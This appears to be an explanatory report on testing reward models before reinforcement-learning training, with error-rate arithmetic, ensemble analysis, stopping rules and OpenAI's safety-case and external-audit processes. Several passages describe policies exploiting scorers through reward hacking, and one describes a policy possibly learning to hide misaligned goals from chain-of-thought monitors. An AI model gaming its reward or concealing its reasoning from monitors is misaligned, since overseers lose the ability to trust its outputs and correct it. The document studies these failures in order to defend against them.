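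Other biases have appeared far more strongly in the trained models, such as the preference for saturated colours in the image generator trained with HPSv2 and the preference for goblins in ChatGPT.

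## Tests a scorer should pass before it is used for safety

A benchmark cannot show what a policy will do once it trains against a scorer, so validation has to include some training. Training runs and human labels are expensive, but cheaper tests can rule out many scorers first. The table lists eight steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. "Evidence" marks steps supported by published experiments or proofs, and "inference" marks steps that follow from the arithmetic of training or from past failures but have not been tested directly. The order of the steps and all the stopping points are inference.

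| Step | Result that should stop use | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement of what the score must distinguish | Raters disagree about which output is right | Inference |
| Minimal pairs for each distinction | The harmful change costs no more than a harmless rewording | Evidence |
| Results by group, dialect and language | Any one group exceeds the error limit | Evidence |
| Search for unlisted biases | A confirmed, harmful bias towards something the policy often produces | Evidence |
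| Small optimisation run with human labels | A serious flaw among the top-scoring outputs, or falling quality as the score rises | Evidence for the effect, inference for its use as a test |
| Independent scorer for evaluation | The two scores diverge and human labels do not explain it away | Evidence |
| Checks during training | Quality falls, or scores leave the range that people have checked | Partly inference |
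| New audit after a change | The changed system fails any step above | Evidence |

### What the score must distinguish

The written statement of the goal should list the differences that must change the score, such as whether a drug is given or withheld, and those that must not, such as dialect. Two groups of raters then label the same sample of outputs. If they disagree about which output is right, nobody can validate a scorer for that goal until the statement is clearer. This step exposes vague goals but misses any distinction nobody thought of.

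The statement should also specify which parts of an output the scorer may read. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read it. OpenAI had earlier graded such reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that the public evidence does not rule out that this led the policy to stop mentioning misaligned goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Restricting the scorer's inputs beforehand is easier than working out later what a policy learned from them.

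### Minimal pairs, groups and unlisted biases

Minimal pairs show whether the score responds to each distinction on the list. Developers should compare how much the score drops after a harmful change with how much it drops after a harmless rewording. They should also report results for each distinction separately, because an overall figure can hide a weakness like Robometer's on wrong drawers.

The size of the score gap matters as well as the ranking. At β = 25, a score advantage of only 0.2 multiplies a wrong version's odds by about 148 if training reaches the optimum. The test pairs should also be in the same form as the inputs the scorer will get during training. The robot reward model built by Kong and colleagues picked a best candidate 33% of the time from generated videos, while a version trained and tested on recordings of the real executions did so 51% of the time.

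Edited pairs can still be unlike anything a policy writes, and they test one change at a time. A scorer that passes these tests may fail on text with several changes at once.

Tests should report both false positives and false negatives for each group, as the guard models' results in Hindi showed, and each group needs enough labeled examples. If a scorer makes no errors on about 300 examples from one group, we can be 95% confident that its error rate for that group is at most 1%. Having 95% confidence in this limit for 20 groups at once takes about 600 error-free examples per group, because the allowed risk of a wrong limit for each group falls from 5% to 0.25%. These tests miss groups that nobody recorded, and if raters misread a dialect, their labels will hide the scorer's errors on it.

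An automated search can then turn up possible biases that nobody had listed, though it misses biases that its judge shares with the scorer. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the scorer is unbiased, unless the same search also finds most of the biases that developers deliberately plant in a copy of the scorer.

### What random samples can certify

Suppose people check n outputs drawn at random from the starting policy and find none that is both flawed and overrated. If the true rate of such outputs were p, a clean sample would occur with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

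p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. So 3,000 clean samples support the claim "below 0.1%".

Under the reweighting formula, that is much less reassuring than it sounds. With βΔ = 8, a flaw in 0.1% of outputs grows to

0.001 · e⁸ / (0.001 · e⁸ + 0.999) ≈ 75%

of outputs after training. The table repeats the calculation for weaker optimisation, again assuming that all sound outputs score about the same and that training reaches the optimum.

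| βΔ | Highest share of flawed outputs after training, given 3,000 clean samples | Clean samples needed to keep that share below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 6,000 |
| 5 | 13% | 44,000 |
| 8 | 75% | 880,000 |

The developer does not know Δ for a flaw that nobody has seen. Keeping the score between 0 and 1 limits Δ to 1, but this helps only if β is small. At β = 25, which corresponds to one of the penalty weights in the experiments with planted patterns, no practical sample would be large enough.

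The bound also assumes that raters recognise every flaw. If they notice only half, the bound rises from 3/n to 6/n. More labels don't help if raters never notice a flaw, such as a plausible invented fact. Several outputs for one prompt tend to share their faults, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples.

Random sampling can therefore certify how often recognisable flaws occur in the policy that produced the sample, on prompts like those sampled. Certifying the policy that results from strong optimisation would take far more labels than most developers can afford.

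### A deliberate small optimisation run

Rare flaws that a scorer rates highly can be detected with fewer human labels if people label only the highest-scoring outputs. For example, a test could draw 1,000 outputs for each of 300 prompts, score all 300,000, and have people label only the top-scoring output for each prompt. If all 300 labeled outputs are sound, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of top-scoring outputs selected this way are flawed. If outputs with a particular flaw always outscore sound ones, and the flaw is equally likely on every prompt, this means the flaw occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 of all outputs. Showing the same with random samples would take 300,000 labels.

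This test would miss a flaw about a fifth of the time if the flaw affected only 1 prompt in 200, however severe it was on those prompts. Prompts on safety-critical topics therefore need their own sample.

Best-of-n sampling finds only what the starting policy already produces. Reinforcement learning can build up a behaviour over many updates, so the next test is to train a small policy against the scorer, with a larger β than the planned run will use. Raters who can't see the scores then label a mix of the highest-scoring and randomly chosen outputs from several checkpoints. The scorer should not be used if the top outputs include a serious flaw, or if human-rated quality falls while the score rises.

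OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it conducted smaller-scale training and evaluations (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted to assess the model's behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, so the test covered more than the reward.

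A small test run misses exploits that only a more capable policy can find. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes in 2022, but their results are weak evidence about today's models, which can exploit software as well as style.

### An independent scorer

People cannot label every checkpoint of a long training run, but a second scorer that never supplies the reward can evaluate all of them and will often reveal exploitation of the first. It misses errors that both scorers make, so developers should use human-labeled outputs to measure how often their errors overlap. If each scorer is wrong on 10% of pairs of outputs and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, and the second scorer misses more than half of the first one's mistakes.

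The second scorer also loses its independence when a team uses it to choose a checkpoint. By picking the checkpoint that the scorer rates highest, the team has begun to optimise against it, so the final evaluation needs human labels or a scorer that was not used to make the choice.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Several scorers can also supply the reward together. Suppose k scorers each have random errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

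σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of scorers can bring it below 0.5σ².

Combining scorers in an ensemble does not reduce a bias that they all share. Scorers built on the same frozen encoder all have its blind spots. Fully fine-tuned reward models can differ more, but they may still inherit the same preferences from their base model. Training on the same preference labels is another source of shared error.

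In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining on reward models. They used T5 language models, which are small by current standards. They built some ensembles from models pretrained separately with different random seeds, and others from a single pretrained model fine-tuned with different seeds. Reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out data gave quite different scores to the outputs of a trained policy. Both types of ensemble reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ones did better.

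Neither type of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors. For example, policies trained for helpfulness drifted towards writing answers as lists. Even the separately pretrained models had the same architecture, pretraining data and preference labels, so the experiment did not test how much a more diverse ensemble would help.

Later results suggest that using different base models is not enough either. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for jargon and vagueness in reward models built on both Gemma and Llama, but all of these models had been trained on the Skywork data. Even two scorers as different as HPSv2 and an object detector did not correct the image generator's distorted objects.

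A more cautious reward takes the lowest score in the ensemble. If five scorers each overrate a flawed output 10% of the time, independently, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases. But if a shared bias makes all five overrate the same 2% of flawed outputs, the lowest score will be too high on at least that 2%, and training will favour those outputs. Taking the minimum also penalises good outputs that any one scorer underrates.

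When a developer combines scorers with different scales, the one with the widest spread can dominate. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes Multi-GRPO, which prevents this by calculating each reward's advantages within the group separately and then adding them with chosen weights. This method can also amplify meaningless gaps when one scorer rates all the outputs nearly alike. The survey also warns that reward models for images are more prone to reward hacking, so agreement among several of them deserves less trust.

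Disagreement among the scorers in an ensemble is often more useful than their average score. When they disagree sharply on an output, the output is probably unlike their training data, and a person should review it. Even when they agree, the score may be wrong.

### Checks and stopping rules during training

Even after a clean small run, remaining flaws grow with further training, which also makes them easier to find. For the flaw that affects 0.1% of outputs, the training with βΔ = 8 can be split into four equal stages. Before training, a random sample of 300 outputs has a 26% chance of including the flaw. After the first stage, the flaw affects 0.7% of outputs and the chance rises to 89%. After the second, it affects 5%, and a sample of 300 will almost certainly include it. A developer who checks only after the fourth stage would find it in three quarters of outputs.

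This works for flaws that a rater can recognise in a single output. Detecting a gradual loss of quality takes more labels. Developers need about 1,600 independent labels at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 45% at the usual significance level. They need fewer if they compare answers to the same prompts.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500. Verma's rewards came from programs such as answer checkers rather than learned scorers, so these checks are still needed when a program replaces a frozen model.

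Developers should write the stopping rules before the run starts. One rule is to pause when human-rated quality falls clearly below its earlier peak, even if the reward is still rising. Another is to pause when typical outputs score higher than any that people labelled in the small run, because developers have no evidence about what such scores mean. They should also track properties that the reward was not meant to change, such as length, refusals, stated confidence and performance in minority dialects.

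OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Reward checks address a different danger but could use the same default, stopping training unless someone can explain the warning. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, but a pause does less harm than training on a bad reward for several more days.

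### Freezing the scorer or updating it

Freezing a scorer keeps its scores comparable across checkpoints and lets investigators reproduce a suspicious result. Retraining it can remove both benefits without anyone noticing, as Jigsaw's unnumbered updates to Perspective API showed.

The drawback of freezing the scorer is that the policy can exploit one error for the whole run, while its outputs become less like those the scorer was trained to score. Developers can correct the error by labeling those outputs and updating the scorer. The off-policy correction described earlier helped even without new labels.

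Each update also produces a new scorer with its own faults that no one has tested for. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for vagueness made errors on lists worse. New labels can introduce errors too, if the policy has learned to write wrong answers that persuade raters. A scorer trained on those labels would reward persuasion more consistently than the previous scorer did.

For safety uses, the better compromise seems to be updating the scorer in stages and keeping it fixed within each one. Between stages, people label the outputs it scored highest, and developers retrain it if necessary and repeat the minimal pairs, group tests and small run on the new version. After a serious error, training should restart from a checkpoint that predates the error, because a policy that has learned to exploit it may keep doing so after it stops being rewarded. No published comparison settles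 how often developers should update a scorer, and updating one with no known errors brings little benefit.

Another option is to reject doubtful scores using calibrated thresholds or models that predict when the scorer overestimates. This leaves the scorer unchanged but requires new labelled failures as the policy changes.

### When an audit expires

An audit covers a specific combination of scorer, policy, task and training strength. A new version of the scorer has to go through every test again. If the starting policy changes, the results on minimal pairs still hold for those pairs, but the optimisation run has to be repeated, because the same correction to a scorer can help one policy and harm another.

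A new task or language also requires a new written statement. So does a larger β, because errors that were rare enough to tolerate can become common even though the scorer hasn't changed.

Developers also need a record of which models each scorer was used to train. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI recommends tracing all later uses of a misaligned model so that staff can undo the effects. The article's own examples of such uses are data generation and grading. If a grader turns out to have a serious bias, developers need to re-evaluate every policy trained on its scores.

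### What developers and regulators ask for

These tests could form part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that any frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue only if it has structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case. OpenAI calls that ideal an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

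Some of the guidelines concern the reward. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants agents and people to review training datasets, and wants graders tuned to penalise models that exploit their environment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi also lists analysis of earlier runs, backtesting and worst-case stress tests. These checks would uncover many faulty rewards, but neither account mentions a maximum error rate for the grader or a test it must pass before training begins. The blogger considers the list a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

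Approval rests with people inside the company. IT之家 reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and have the power to veto the run. A veto could stop a run with a badly tested reward if the reviewers ask for the evidence.

OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, which NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* attributes to tighter security controls and a ban on internet access during training. Those measures limit the damage a badly trained model can do but do not make the reward more accurate. By November, the company's new processes included safety cases, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review of models and safeguards before each new stage. Such a review could include the scorer, though OpenAI does not list it separately in its account of these stages.

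Government rules focus on the finished model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers frontier models, and the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both laws, applies its risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A reward model that just scores training outputs would probably be reviewed only as part of the evidence about the model it trained.

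The closest thing to outside validation of a reward is a pilot that began in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions. A team of six will work inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training.

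Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Whether the reward encourages subversion is a narrower question than whether it is accurate, since a scorer can overrate long answers or misjudge a dialect without encouraging subversion. Answering it properly will still require evidence about which outputs the graders rewarded.
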